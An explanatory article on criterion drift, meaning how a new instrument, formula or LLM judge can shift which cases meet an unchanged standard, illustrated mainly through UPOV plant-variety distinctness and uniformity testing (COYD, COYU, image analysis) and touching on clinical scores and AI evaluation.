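# How automated measurement can change the standard it applies: plant variety tests, clinical scores and AI evaluation

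## What does it mean for a measurement to move a standard?

Criterion drift is a change in which cases fall into a category even though the written rule for that category has stayed the same. It can happen whenever one way of measuring replaces another, and it has become a practical concern as formulas, image models and large language models take over judgements that experts used to make. A plant office grants a breeder exclusive rights in a new variety only if the variety is "clearly distinguishable" from known varieties. A doctor may reserve a strong drug for patients whose disease is "severe". An AI company may delay a release until enough of the system's answers are "good", and may use an LLM judge (a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems) to grade them. In each case, a new method of measurement can change which varieties, patients or answers qualify,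 even if the wording of the rule stays the same.

### Taking a category apart

Suppose a guideline reserves a drug for "severe" eczema. The sentence in the guideline is the standard, the rule, usually in words, for which cases belong in the category. For an LLM judge, the standard is usually a rubric, the written criteria that a human or machine judge has to apply. The property is what the standard refers to, here the state of the patient's skin and perhaps the misery it causes. The instrument is whatever produces the score, such as a dermatologist with a scoring sheet, a formula, an image model or a language model.

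The category boundary is the point at which patients pass from "moderate" to "severe" in practice. It can be found only by looking at treatment decisions, not by reading the guideline. For example, one patient gets the drug and another with slightly clearer skin does not.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Eczema can get worse across a whole city, so more patients count as severe under an unchanged boundary. A clinic can buy a better camera and still classify every patient as before. In criterion drift, the boundary moves while the standard stays the same. This can happen without a machine, as when a panel of dermatologists grows stricter over ten years.

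The reference standard is the set of labels, usually from experts, against which people test an instrument. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. If the experts systematically underrate eczema on dark skin, a machine that copies them perfectly will match the reference standard but make the same error, which lowers its construct validity.

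### A thousand cases

Suppose experts look at 1,000 cases and call 100 of them positive. A machine then scores the same cases. It calls 95 of the experts' positives positive and the other 5 negative, and it also calls 45 cases positive that the experts had called negative.

| | Machine positive | Machine negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts positive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Experts negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
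| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The experts and the machine agree on 95 + 855 = 950 cases, or 95%. Since most cases are negative, much of that agreement would arise by chance. The usual correction is kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance. If the experts and the machine had each assigned positives at random at their own rates, both would have labelled 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4% of cases positive and 0.90 × 0.86 = 77.4% negative. Chance agreement is therefore 78.8%, and kappa is (0.950 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.76.

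The machine calls 140 cases positive where the experts called 100, and the experts had called almost a third of those 140 negative. Yet the figures above look reassuring, and so do the error rates, because the machine agrees with the experts on 95% of their positives and 95% of their negatives.

Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of disagreement (45 + 5 = 50), while the size of the category depends on the difference between them (45 − 5 = 40). A second machine that misses 25 positives and adds 25 would also agree with the experts 95% of the time but leave the number of positives at 100. Its kappa would be lower, about 0.72, because chance agreement rises to 82%. Someone choosing between the two machines by kappa would therefore pick the one that enlarges the category.

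The size of the shift also depends on the mix of cases. If the experts call 500 of the 1,000 cases positive, a machine with the first machine's error rates misses 25 of those and adds 25 others, so the total stays the same. If the experts call only 10 positive, the machine labels about 59 positive, nearly six times as many. A trial on a balanced set of cases can therefore hide a shift that appears when the instrument is used on a population in which the category is rare.

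The effect of the shift depends on what the category is used to decide. If a positive earns a legal right, 45 applicants per thousand obtain an exclusive right that the experts would have refused, and 5 lose one that the experts would have granted. If a positive leads to treatment, a health service that budgeted for 100 courses of a drug has to provide 140, and 45 people whom the experts would not have treated are exposed to its side effects. If the category is "harmful answer" and a company releases an AI system only when no more than 12% of its test answers are harmful, the system is released under the experts' count of 10% but not under the machine's count of 14%. If the category were "acceptable answer" and the company required a minimum percentage, the same shift would make release easier.

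The machine may still be right, because the 45 extra patients may be people whom the experts should have treated all along. To find out, someone has to examine the property being measured, for instance by checking whether those 45, left untreated, deteriorate as untreated patients with agreed severe disease do. More agreement statistics on the same table would not answer the question.

### What criterion drift is not

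Random error also puts cases on the wrong side of the line, but it does not keep putting the same ones there. If the machine scores the thousand cases again and picks a different 45 each time, it is noisy. If the same 45 come back, the boundary has moved. The head count alone can mislead here, because noise by itself tends to swell a rare category: more cases usually sit just below the line than just above it, so an even scatter pushes more of them up than down. The budget suffers equally either way. The remedy differs, though, since averaging repeated scores reduces noise and does nothing about a displaced boundary. (Statistical tests exist for lopsided tables like the one above.)

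A committee that openly revises a standard may reclassify far more cases than any criterion drift would. But when it rewrites the definition of severe disease or publishes a new cut-off, it gives its reasons and sets a date, so patients and doctors can see the change and know whom to complain to. Criterion drift may well happen without anyone deciding to change the standard.

Goodhart's law is harder to keep separate. It began with the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",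 to Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* explains the first two in some detail. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the measure gives worse results than the measure suggests. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, only some of whom are good. In the extremal kind, selecting hard on the measure leads into a range where its old correlation with the goal no longer holds.

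The damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the damage is slight. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M, so pursuing the highest scores does harm.

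Through all of this, the instrument scores the same case the same way, but people bring it different cases or pick from a different part of the range. In criterion drift, the same cases get different scores. An anchor set, which is a fixed set of cases with frozen labels that someone rescores from time to time, can help distinguish the two. Goodhart's law alone doesn't change the anchor set's scores, but a moved boundary can show up in them if the set contains cases near the line. The two effects can also reinforce each other. Once applicants learn what sort of case the machine newly admits, they will send in more of that sort.

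The similar term "criteria drift", in the plural, has a narrower meaning. Shreya Shankar and colleagues use it to describe people revising their own criteria while they grade a model's outputs.

### How a boundary moves

The common routes are these, and a single change of instrument can combine several of them.

- A number replaces a vague word. "Clearly" becomes a difference that passes a statistical test at a chosen level, and arithmetic settles the cases that examiners used to argue about.
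- The instrument resolves finer differences. Two leaves that look alike to an examiner may differ by a millimetre on camera, and if any reliable difference counts, more pairs of plants count as different.
- Someone sets the cut-off on one population and applies it to another. A score tuned on hospital patients can sort people quite differently in a general practice.
- A new version replaces the old one under the same name. The rubric stays word for word the same while the model that applies it does not.
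- Experts come to follow the machine. If they see its score before they give their own, their labels move towards it.

The last of these makes the others harder to detect. As the experts adapt, measured agreement rises, and the labels that could have revealed the shift change too.

### Whether the new instrument measures the same thing

Defenders of a new instrument usually say that it measures the same thing as the old one, only better. Physicists and philosophers have argued over such claims for about a century, mostly about length and temperature.

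Percy Bridgman's laboratory at Harvard reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed, so each new record needed a new way of measuring pressure, as Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman argued that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which people measure it. One finds the length of a house lot by laying a rod end to end. A surveyor finds the length of a large tract of land by measuring angles between beams of light, assuming that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. A physicist finds the distance between planes of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. Bridgman considered these different concepts that strictly deserve different names. He accepted the shared name "length" as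 a convenience, as long as the operations give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever more than one can be carried out. Even then, he warned, more accurate work may one day show that they disagree in less familiar parts of the range.

On this view, the experts and the machine in the worked example measure two different things, severe-1 and severe-2, which give different results in the 50 disputed cases. Making this distinction is useful even for someone who rejects the theory behind it, because it raises the question of which cases the testers used to compare the two methods. If they used only textbook cases, plainly severe or plainly mild, their comparison justifies using one name for both measurements in those cases, but not in the less clear ones, where the boundary lies.

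As a theory of meaning, though, operationalism makes every method automatically valid, because the method defines the concept. Chang's encyclopedia entry credits this objection to Donald Gillies. Nobody could then ask whether the machine is right about severe disease, and construct validity would be meaningless. Carl Hempel complained that science would have far too many separate concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his original formula went too far when taken out of context. A hospital with one guideline and one drug also has little use for separate concepts of severe-1 and severe-2, because it has to decide who gets treated.

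Chang's own account, from the 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, allows a new instrument to correct the old one. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang described how people first trusted the thermoscope, a tube of liquid without a numbered scale, because it rose when they felt warm and fell when they felt cold. Later they began to trust it over their own skin. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives one reading. Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for starting an inquiry from an imperfect standard and using the results to refine or correct that standard.

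In a passage from *Inventing Temperature* quoted in NYU lecture notes, Chang requires a new standard to have "sufficient agreement" with the prior one. He means an intent to respect the prior standard as far as is plausible, and he expressly allows the new standard to contradict it. The notes also take from the book a distinction between steps that enrich a standard, for example by adding numbers to an ordering, and steps that correct its content. The 45 extra cases might be a correction.

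They might also be an artefact, and thermometry shows how easily that happens. Makers could set mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. In between, according to a table of Chang's in the NYU notes, a mercury reading of 50 corresponded to 44 on alcohol and 26 on water. A rule that applied "above 45 degrees" would have applied to the mercury reading but not the other two. Agreement on the clear cases did not guarantee agreement in the middle of the scale, where a category boundary is likely to lie.

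The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault approached the problem in the nineteenth century by testing which type of thermometer agreed best with others of its own type. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This made air the better choice of standard but didn't prove that its readings were true. Similarly, consistency is a good reason to prefer a machine that returns identical scores every time over erratic experts, but the machine can still draw the line in the wrong place.

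Chang has also spoken to psychiatrists who despaired because their diagnostic categories changed with every edition of the manual. On The HPS Podcast, Chang recalled telling them that shifting categories are acceptable as long as someone manages the shifting iteratively. Unnoticed criterion drift fails that condition, because nobody is managing a shift that nobody knows has happened.

In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2013) emphasizes the inference from an instrument's indications to measurement outcomes. Indications include the position of a pointer or the digits on a display, while outcomes are claims about the object with some uncertainty attached. The inference requires a model of the instrument, the object and the surroundings. The central part of this model is a calibration function, which relates possible values of the quantity to possible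 indications and to outside influences. Different assumptions yield different functions, and so different outcomes from the same indication.

An image model that returns 0.62 for a photograph of eczema has, in these terms, produced an indication. "Severe" is an outcome, and it rests on assumptions about lighting, skin tone, the camera and the cut-off. If a clinic changes the cut-off or the lamps, the boundary can move even if the software stays the same. People can then investigate whether two instruments measure the same thing by trying to model both so that their indications point to one quantity, with compatible uncertainties. Timekeepers did this with Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale now used worldwide, which is compatible with the older astronomical scales and much less uncertain. Tal stresses how painstakingly its designers worked for that continuity.

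Tal doubts that the same gradual convergence will work for questionnaires on well-being or quality of life, and cites Anna Alexandrova's point that ethical considerations bear on construct validity there as much as stability does. In this respect, "severe", "clearly distinguishable" and "good answer" are more like well-being than temperature. Where the line should be drawn depends partly on what the category is for and on who is harmed when it is wrong, and even exact agreement between two instruments does not settle either question.

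## How is a new plant variety judged distinct, and what does a machine change?

Plant breeders' rights give the breeder of a new plant variety a temporary monopoly over it, much as a patent does for an inventor. UPOV, the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, sets common rules for the countries that grant these rights. A variety qualifies if it is new, distinct, uniform and stable. Whether it is new depends mostly on when the breeder first sold it. A plant office examines distinctness, uniformity and stability in a DUS test, which usually means growing the candidate variety, often for two or three seasons, near the varieties it most resembles.

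Under Article 7 of UPOV's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991), a variety is distinct if it is "clearly distinguishable" from every other variety that is common knowledge when the breeder applies, but the treaty does not define "clearly".

A breeder's right lasts at least 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines. During that time nobody else may multiply the variety commercially, sell it, export it or import it without permission, though anyone may use it to breed new varieties. The right also covers varieties that are not clearly distinguishable from the protected one. Article 7 therefore affects both whether a new variety can be protected and how far an existing right extends. If smaller differences start to count as clear, more new varieties can qualify for protection and existing rights cover less.

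According to UPOV's *Examining Distinctness* (2015), "common knowledge" can include a variety anywhere in the world that is on sale, in an official register or alive in a publicly accessible collection. If an office overlooks such a variety and grants a right in something indistinguishable from it, the authorities must later declare the right void.

### From a field of plants to a verdict

Examiners work through a list of characteristics that UPOV publishes for each crop. UPOV's *Trial Design and Techniques Used in the Examination of Distinctness* (2022), known as TGP/8, sorts these by how they vary. Qualitative characteristics have separate states, such as male and female plants. Quantitative characteristics vary along a single scale, such as stem length, which UPOV divides into states from very short (1) to very long (9). Pseudo-qualitative characteristics, such as leaf shape or flower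 colour, vary in more than one dimension. Examiners record each state as a number, called a note. UPOV's crop guidelines do not specify how large a difference in a quantitative characteristic makes two varieties distinct.

An examiner may measure a characteristic with a ruler, a balance or a count, or may judge it by eye. UPOV's term "visual" also covers smell, taste and touch, and it includes matching a petal against a printed colour chart. The examiner may make one record for a whole plot or a separate record for each plant.

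The office cannot grow every known rose beside each new one, so it uses written descriptions to exclude varieties that are plainly different and plants the rest in the trial with the candidate. An examiner can then compare the candidate with the other varieties side by side, compare the notes recorded for each variety, or run a statistical test on the measurements.

These methods give "clearly" different meanings, and did so long before cameras were used to measure plants. In *Minimum Distances Between Varieties* (1983), UPOV restated the rules it then applied. For a true qualitative characteristic, two varieties only had to show different states. For a measured characteristic, the difference had to pass a statistical test with a 1% probability of error and be in the same direction in two consecutive seasons or in two out of three. For a characteristic normally judged by eye, an examiner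 comparing two varieties directly could note any visible difference that could in principle be measured. UPOV admitted that this last group had caused the most difficulty in interpretation.

When a verdict is in doubt, the office can run a blind test. It mixes plants of the two varieties in a random order and asks a judge, sometimes the breeder, to identify each one. UPOV suggests unequal numbers, such as 51 of one variety and 69 of the other, so that the judge cannot use the totals to work out the answers.

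### The COYD threshold

For measured characteristics, especially in cross-pollinated crops such as ryegrass, whose plants vary a good deal within a variety, many offices use the combined-over-years distinctness criterion, or COYD. It gives the smallest difference between two varieties' averages that counts as distinct:

LSD = t × √2 × √(M / n)

LSD is the "least significant difference" and n is the number of years. M, the varieties-by-years mean square, measures how much the differences between varieties change from year to year. If one ryegrass always comes into ear four days after another, that pair adds nothing to M, but it adds a lot if the gap is one day in a wet year and seven in a dry one. The √2 appears because both averages in the comparison are uncertain. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the chosen risk of error (1% in UPOV's worked examples)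 and on how much data went into M.

In one of UPOV's examples, an office grows eleven established ryegrass varieties and three candidates for three years and records the days to ear emergence. M is 2.54 and t is 2.779, so the threshold is 3.6 days. One candidate averages 73 days. It is distinct from an established variety that averages 68 days, but not from the five that average between 71 and 76, so it must differ from each of those five in at least one other characteristic.

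The 3.6-day threshold depended on the weather, the varieties in the trial and the consistency of the measurements, not on an examiner's choice, and different years would have produced a different figure. The threshold is higher for characteristics that behave less consistently. The number of varieties also affects it, because M is less reliable in a small trial and t increases to compensate.

### How precision lowers the bar

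M combines real differences in how varieties respond to different years with error in each year's average. The error comes from patchy soil, which plants happened to be sampled and the measuring itself. A better instrument reduces the error but not the real differences.

Suppose the real variety-by-year variance is 3 and the error variance of a variety's average in one year is 1, so M is 4. With three years of trials and t = 2.6, the threshold is 2.6 × √2 × √(4/3), or about 4.2. If better measurement halves the error variance, M drops to 3.5 and the threshold to about 4.0. If the office instead relied on one trial and compared the difference with error alone, the same improvement would lower the threshold from 2.6 × √2 × √1, or about 3.7, to 2.6.

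| Threshold | Error variance 1 | Error variance 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYD, three years | 4.2 | 4.0 | −6% |
| One trial, error only | 3.7 | 2.6 | −29% |

Even an instrument with no error would lower the COYD threshold in this example by only 13%. UPOV's guide likewise states that precision within a year helps COYD only indirectly, because the test depends on how varieties change between years.

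The bottom row of the table is close to the "2x1%" criterion, which offices use and UPOV also accepts. Under this criterion, two varieties are distinct if they differ in the same direction at the 1% level in at least two of three years, and each year's test uses that year's error. Halving the error lowers each yearly threshold by the full 29%. UPOV calculates that the two criteria are about equally strict over three years when the square root of the ratio of M to the error variance is 1.7, and that COYD is stricter above that. In the example, this figure rises from 2 to about 2.6. An office that bought a better camera would therefore loosen its standard much more under the 2x1% rule than under COYD.

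A camera alone is unlikely to halve the error, since much of it comes from differences between plants, which remain however accurate the measurement. But a camera could have a similar effect by making measurement so easy that the office measures more plants. UPOV recognized this problem in its 1983 paper, explaining that it had prescribed fixed sample sizes instead of minimum ones because statistical methods give results with the same degree of probability only if the sample size is fixed.

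The COYD figure of 6% could also be too low. If a different person measures the plants each year, and each measures curly leaves, say, a little differently, those differences look like varieties changing rank between years. The example counts this variation in the part of M that it treats as real, but a camera with a fixed procedure would remove some of it too.

People disagree about what "clearly" means in Article 7. A significance test shows that a difference is unlikely to be zero, but not that it is large. As instruments and trials improve, smaller differences pass the test, and a purely statistical reading would count them all as clear.

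Yang (2026), in *Minimum Distance of Varieties*, a presentation to UPOV from China's agriculture ministry, looked at the number of rows of grain on an ear of maize. This number is always even, and a difference of two rows normally counts as clearly distinguishable. Across 128 varieties grown in 2019 and 2020, with 20 samples each, the COYD threshold was 1.07 rows at the 5% level. At the stricter 1% level it would be about 1.4. Averages can differ by 1.5 rows, so some pairs that fail the customary rule would pass the formula. Yang asked whether offices should test for a fixed "breeding distance" instead of testing against zero. With a fixed minimum, a more precise instrument could make verdicts more reliable without letting ever smaller differences through.

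### Cameras in plant offices

Plant offices have discussed image analysis at UPOV meetings since the late 1980s. When UPOV surveyed its members in 2012, it got 22 replies from 21 members, with England and Scotland answering separately. UPOV's *Revision of Document TGP/8* (2013) reports that ten used image analysis routinely, and ten others neither used it nor planned to. Users mostly measured the size and shape of seeds, leaves, roots and bulbs, and only France used it for colour. Finland estimated that measuring rye grains this way took 10–20% as long as measuring them by hand. Each member had its own software, and all the routine users used the results in their DUS decisions.

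In March 2012, UPOV's Technical Committee asked for its draft guidance to describe image analysis as an alternative way of observing a characteristic, not the principal one. The current guidance requires that examiners also be able to observe the characteristic by eye or measure it by hand. It compares the software to an "advanced ruler".

Measuring software needs a stricter definition than a person does. An expert asked for the length of a bean pod can just measure it, but software needs rules for where the pod stops and the stem starts, and whether length follows the curve. UPOV gives the example of redefining pod length as the length of the pod's central axis without the stem, and warns that such a change may leave some varieties' measurements the same while shifting others systematically. Suppose an examiner used to measure pods with a ruler from tip to tip. Under the new definition,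 straight pods would keep their old length and curved ones would measure longer, so two varieties that used to tie on length could become distinct on it only because one is more curved. UPOV considers such a refinement harmless as long as people know about it and account for it, and it advises offices to consult crop experts and plot machine measurements against manual ones.

Software can also measure things that no examiner ever measured, and this could move the boundary further than precision does. British experts made the case for it in *TGP/12 Section 3* (2005), a paper for UPOV. They wrote that new characteristics were particularly useful in crops whose varieties are hard to tell apart, and that offices could derive them at no extra recording cost. The statistical price is easy to work out. If each characteristic carries a 1% risk of separating two identical varieties by chance, twenty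 independent characteristics carry a risk of about 18%. (A candidate has to be distinct from all its neighbours, which reduces the danger where there are several close ones. It must also be uniform in any new characteristic, which gives it another way to fail.)

UPOV has mostly ruled this out. Its draft guidance in *Revision of Document TGP/8* (2014) still included a passage on characteristics that people find hard to observe, such as the complete outline of an onion or the exact area of infection on a leaf. The following year, UPOV's editorial committee noticed that the passage contradicted the rule that examiners must be able to observe the characteristic themselves. *Revision of Document TGP/8* (2015) records the committee's recommendation to delete the passage, and the 2022 guide does not contain it.

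Colour measurement has advanced since the 2012 survey. Choe's *Image Analysis in DUS Testing* (2026) describes software that the Korea Seed & Variety Service uses to match petals and other plant parts to the Royal Horticultural Society's colour chart. An operator calibrates the photograph with a card of 24 known colours and marks the area of interest. The program reads the red, green and blue values of every pixel there, keeps the 20 most dominant values and finds the closest match for each among 920 chart colours. It then recommends representative colours based on the area they cover. The examiner confirms the result, according to UPOV's *Report* (2026) on the June meeting of its working party on testing methods.

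The software does not decide whether two varieties are distinct, and its errors should be fairly easy to trace because it relies on stored chart values instead of a deep learning model. It could still shift the boundary between distinct and not distinct in two ways. Ranking colours by area may drop a thin margin or a few small spots that an examiner would have noticed. Examiners also see the recommended colour before they confirm it, so they may favour it when a neighbouring chart colour is also plausible. An office could check for this bias by having some examiners choose the colour before they see the software's recommendation.

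Naktuinbouw, the Dutch inspection service for horticulture, is developing an AI model for an earlier stage of the test. The model uses photographs of flowers to help select similar varieties to compare with the candidate. According to UPOV's report, it still needs calibration. The choice of comparison varieties can decide the outcome. Including an unnecessary variety wastes a plot, but if the model leaves out the one variety that the candidate duplicates, the candidate may appear distinct from everything else in the trial and the office may grant a right it should not. Different lighting in two photographs might be enough to cause this mistake, and the trial data would not reveal it because the missing variety was never planted.

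Offices already use formulas for this step, but people can read them. A program called GAIA adds up points for the differences between two varieties, using weights set by a crop expert. In a maize example in UPOV's guide, two varieties get 6 points because one has a conical ear and the other a cylindrical one, 2 points for a difference in the number of grain rows, and 3 for a difference in plant length. The total of 11 exceeds the expert's threshold of 10, so the program treats the pair as distinct. A breeder who thinks ear shape deserves 4 points can say so. Similarity as measured by a model trained on photographs is harder to dispute, and the practical safeguard is to test how often the model misses varieties that experts would have picked.

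### How far apart should two varieties be?

Breeders and officials were arguing about the "minimum distance" required between varieties well before AI arrived. In 1983 UPOV listed reasons for the growing pressure on this distance. Breeders increasingly worked from the same parent material, so their varieties became more alike. New techniques also let a competitor transfer one characteristic into a protected variety and sell the result without paying royalties.

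CIOPORA, an association of breeders of ornamental and fruit plants, wants a larger minimum distance between varieties. Dominique Thevenon put its case to UPOV's Technical Committee in *Minimum Distance / Distinctness* (2016). CIOPORA argued that a small distance makes a breeder's right easy to get but worth little, because a rival can obtain one for a near copy. It proposed that only characteristics important for the crop should count, and that a difference of one note should usually not be enough for quantitative and pseudo-qualitative characteristics. A panel for each crop, including breeders, would decide which characteristics matter. CIOPORA also wanted to abolish blind tests because, in its view, a variety whose distinctness is in doubt is not clearly distinguishable.

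CIOPORA (2019) also argues from the wording of European Union law, which requires a variety to be "distinguished" from other plant groupings to meet the definition, but clearly distinguishable to be protected. UPOV's treaty uses the same two terms. "Clearly distinguishable" presumably demands more than "distinguished", but the wording does not establish how much more, or that the additional requirement should be commercial importance.

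To see what its proposal would do, CIOPORA drew up mock test protocols that classed 25 of 57 characteristics as unimportant for apples, 22 of 54 for roses and 16 of 60 for pelargoniums. Researchers then re-examined 50 recently protected varieties of each species on paper. According to AIPH (2018), the international association of horticultural producers, dropping those characteristics affected distinctness, but the exercise also showed that someone would have to study actual plants.

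China has raised the same issue on a much larger scale. Yang reported that it had received 101,372 applications for plant breeders' rights by the end of 2025, almost a third of them for maize, and that a growing number of varieties differed only slightly in one or two characteristics. UPOV's working party noted this difficulty at the June 2026 meeting, including applications based on small differences in commercially irrelevant characteristics.

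The legal case against a wider distance between varieties is strong, at least if "important" means commercially important. The treaty's earlier text required a variety to differ in one or more "important characteristics", which UPOV had interpreted as important for telling varieties apart, not valuable. The 1991 text dropped the word "important". UPOV's *Guidance for the Preparation of Laws Based on the 1991 Act* (2024) also includes the treaty's ban on any "further or different conditions" for a grant, which a test of commercial merit would arguably breach. British law takes the opposite approach to CIOPORA and requires characteristics "capable of a precise description", according to its schedule *Conditions for the grant of plant breeders' rights*.

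There is also a practical case for accepting small differences, because some of what makes a variety valuable, such as yield or flavour, may be hard to examine in a DUS trial. A breeder who improves the flavour of an apple may have only a slightly different leaf to show the examiner. That difference has no value in itself, but it identifies the variety that deserves protection. Under CIOPORA's rule, the breeder could be refused a right and might even infringe the older one, since requiring a wider distance between varieties also broadens every existing right. Breeders with large portfolios would benefit most from that, which is a reason for caution about letting breeders sit on the panels. The 1991 treaty already has a separate remedy for near copies. A variety "essentially derived" from a protected one can count as distinct and get its own right, but its breeder needs the older breeder's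 permission to sell it.

Neither side's argument depends on cameras. But if statistics alone set the distance required between varieties, that distance shrinks as measurement improves. The standard of an office that has not decided how large a difference should count therefore depends partly on its equipment.

### Has automation changed who gets a grant?

The documented effects of image analysis mostly concern workload. Finland saved time on rye. The British experts reported in 2005 that automation let them analyse more varieties with the same resources and improved the discrimination between varieties. Better discrimination could well lead to more grants, but they gave no figures for this, and there are none in UPOV's 2012 survey or the 2026 presentations from Korea and China.

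More direct evidence comes from a comparison, presented by France at the June 2026 meeting, of the statistical programs that offices use for COYD and the related test of uniformity. According to UPOV's report, the results generally agreed, but in some cases the choice of program would have changed the decision. France is still investigating why. The differences arose in the calculation, not the measurement, and the comparison doesn't show how often the choice of program has changed a grant.

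The other effects are feared, and each has a plausible mechanism. Thresholds could fall as cameras improve, examiners could defer to a suggested colour, and a model could leave a similar variety out of the trial. China's crowded register is weak evidence for any of these effects. Yang attributes the shrinking distances between varieties to the number of varieties, and the causes that UPOV listed in 1983 would bring in more near-identical candidates even if every office still measured with rulers.

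An office could find out fairly cheaply whether measuring by camera changes its decisions. It would measure the same plants by hand and by camera for two or three seasons, run COYD on both sets of measurements, and count the pairs of varieties that change from "not distinct" to "distinct" or back. The scatterplot that UPOV recommends, of machine measurements against manual ones, doesn't show these changes. The two methods can agree closely on length even when the threshold calculated from one of them is lower.

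## What happened when plant offices changed their formulas and turned to DNA?

For two years, British test centres have been running a similar comparison, but between two formulas rather than between a ruler and a camera. *United Kingdom software innovations* (Vernon, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centres put the same measurements through the old calculation and its intended replacement, then discuss cases where the verdicts differ.

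Both calculations are versions of COYU, the combined-over-years uniformity criterion. COYD is its counterpart for distinctness. In a crop such as ryegrass, an office has to decide how much variation between plants is too much. UPOV's general rule is that a new variety should not vary significantly more than comparable varieties already known, and COYU expresses that limit as a number.

### How COYU sets a limit

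Varieties with larger plants often vary more in size than those with smaller ones. A single limit would be harsh on the tall varieties and easy on the short ones, so COYU compares a candidate with known varieties that have a similar average. UPOV's *The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity Criterion (COYU)* (2020) sets out the steps, which an office repeats for each characteristic:

1. Examiners measure individual plants. The office calculates the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, within each plot and averages it over the plots.
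2. It adds 1 to each variety's SD and takes the natural logarithm, which makes the figures easier to analyse.
3. For each year, it ranks the known varieties by their average and works out a trend, meaning the usual log SD at each point in the ranking. In the older version the trend is a moving average over nine varieties: the variety itself and four neighbours on either side.
4. It subtracts the trend from each variety's log SD, adds back the overall average, and averages the results over the years.

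The candidate fails if its adjusted figure is above this limit:

limit = S + t × √(V × (1/k + 1/(Rk)))

Here S is the average adjusted figure for the R known varieties, V is the variance among them and k is the number of years. The multiplier t depends on the probability level, which is the share of satisfactory candidates that the office is willing to fail by chance. A lower level gives a larger t and a more lenient limit.

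### Why 0.1% really meant about 0.3%

In 2008 Kristian Kristensen, a Danish expert, told UPOV's working party on computing that the variance in this formula was too small. One reason is that each known variety is compared with a moving average of nine varieties that includes itself, which pulls the average towards it, while a candidate is not included in the average. If varieties scatter around the true trend with a variance of 1, known varieties scatter around the moving average with a variance of 8/9, and candidates with a variance of about 10/9. The formula therefore understates a candidate's chance variation by about a fifth and sets the limit too low.

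By 2013 the working party had concluded that the method was too strict and that offices were compensating by using very low probability levels, such as 0.1%. With many known varieties and a normal distribution, understating the variance by a fifth makes a test set at 0.1% fail about 0.3% of satisfactory candidates, and a test set at 1% fail about 1.9%.

The working party agreed to replace the moving average with a cubic smoothing spline, a flexible curve fitted to the known varieties. British and Danish experts had tried it on simulated candidates that were as uniform as the known varieties, so a test at the 5% level should have failed 5% of them. According to UPOV's *Method of calculation of COYU* (2013), the version they recommended failed 4.7–5% when the underlying trend was a straight line and just under 6% when it was a simple curve. It failed 7–8% when the trend was wavy, but the experts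 thought, based on real crop data, that the spline would be flexible enough in practice.

An office that adopted the spline also had to change the official level to keep the category boundary where it was. The 0.1% level had been making up for the moving average's understated variance. The spline removed that error, so keeping 0.1% would have let less uniform varieties through. In a practical exercise reported in 2017, 0.3% with the spline came closest to the decisions offices reached with 0.1% under the moving average, and 2% came closest to 1%. Those are almost exactly the levels one would expect from the understated variance.

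Kristensen warned in 2008 that correcting every bias would make new tests incomparable with past ones. Choosing the probability level afterwards largely avoided this problem, provided the earlier decisions were worth matching. Wallace, who leads a variety-testing team at the crop research organisation NIAB in Cambridge, wrote in *New technology in DUS testing* that the British change was meant to improve the calculation without changing the uniformity criteria.

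British experts checked this in 2022 by running both versions on historical data for perennial ryegrass, pea, onion, swede and oilseed rape. UPOV's *The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity Criterion (COYU)* (2022) reports few differences in decisions, all in marginal cases, which suggests the boundary had hardly moved. The work also drew attention to a group of candidates for which neither version has much data.

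### Candidates outside the known range

Suppose the known ryegrasses in a trial average between 40 and 60 centimetres and a candidate averages 75. The trial has no known variety of that height to show how much such plants normally vary. Both versions of COYU therefore extrapolate, or extend the trend beyond the data, but they do it differently. The moving average continues as a flat line from the outermost varieties, while the spline continues as a straight line at whatever slope it had reached. In one British illustration, a candidate lies below the flat line, and so looks more uniform than expected, but well above the sloping one.

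The moving average also uses a constant margin for uncertainty above the trend, while the spline's margin widens with distance. The wider margin makes the test more forgiving for a very unusual candidate, but the new version can still be stricter than the old one, depending on the slope and the distance.

COYU has had this problem from the start, but experts identified it only while developing the spline. Until then nobody routinely flagged such cases, and the software returned a decision on them as it did on any other.

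To see how common extrapolation was, the British experts looked at three years of ryegrass results, which included 105 candidates and 4,640 cases. A case is one candidate assessed on one characteristic. They measured extrapolation with an index that divides the spline's prediction error for the candidate by its error for the nearest known variety. An index of 1 means the candidate is inside the range of the known varieties, and 1.2 means its error is 20% larger than the nearest variety's.

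| Extrapolation index above | Share of cases | Share of candidates with at least one such case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.4% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 2.3% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 14% |

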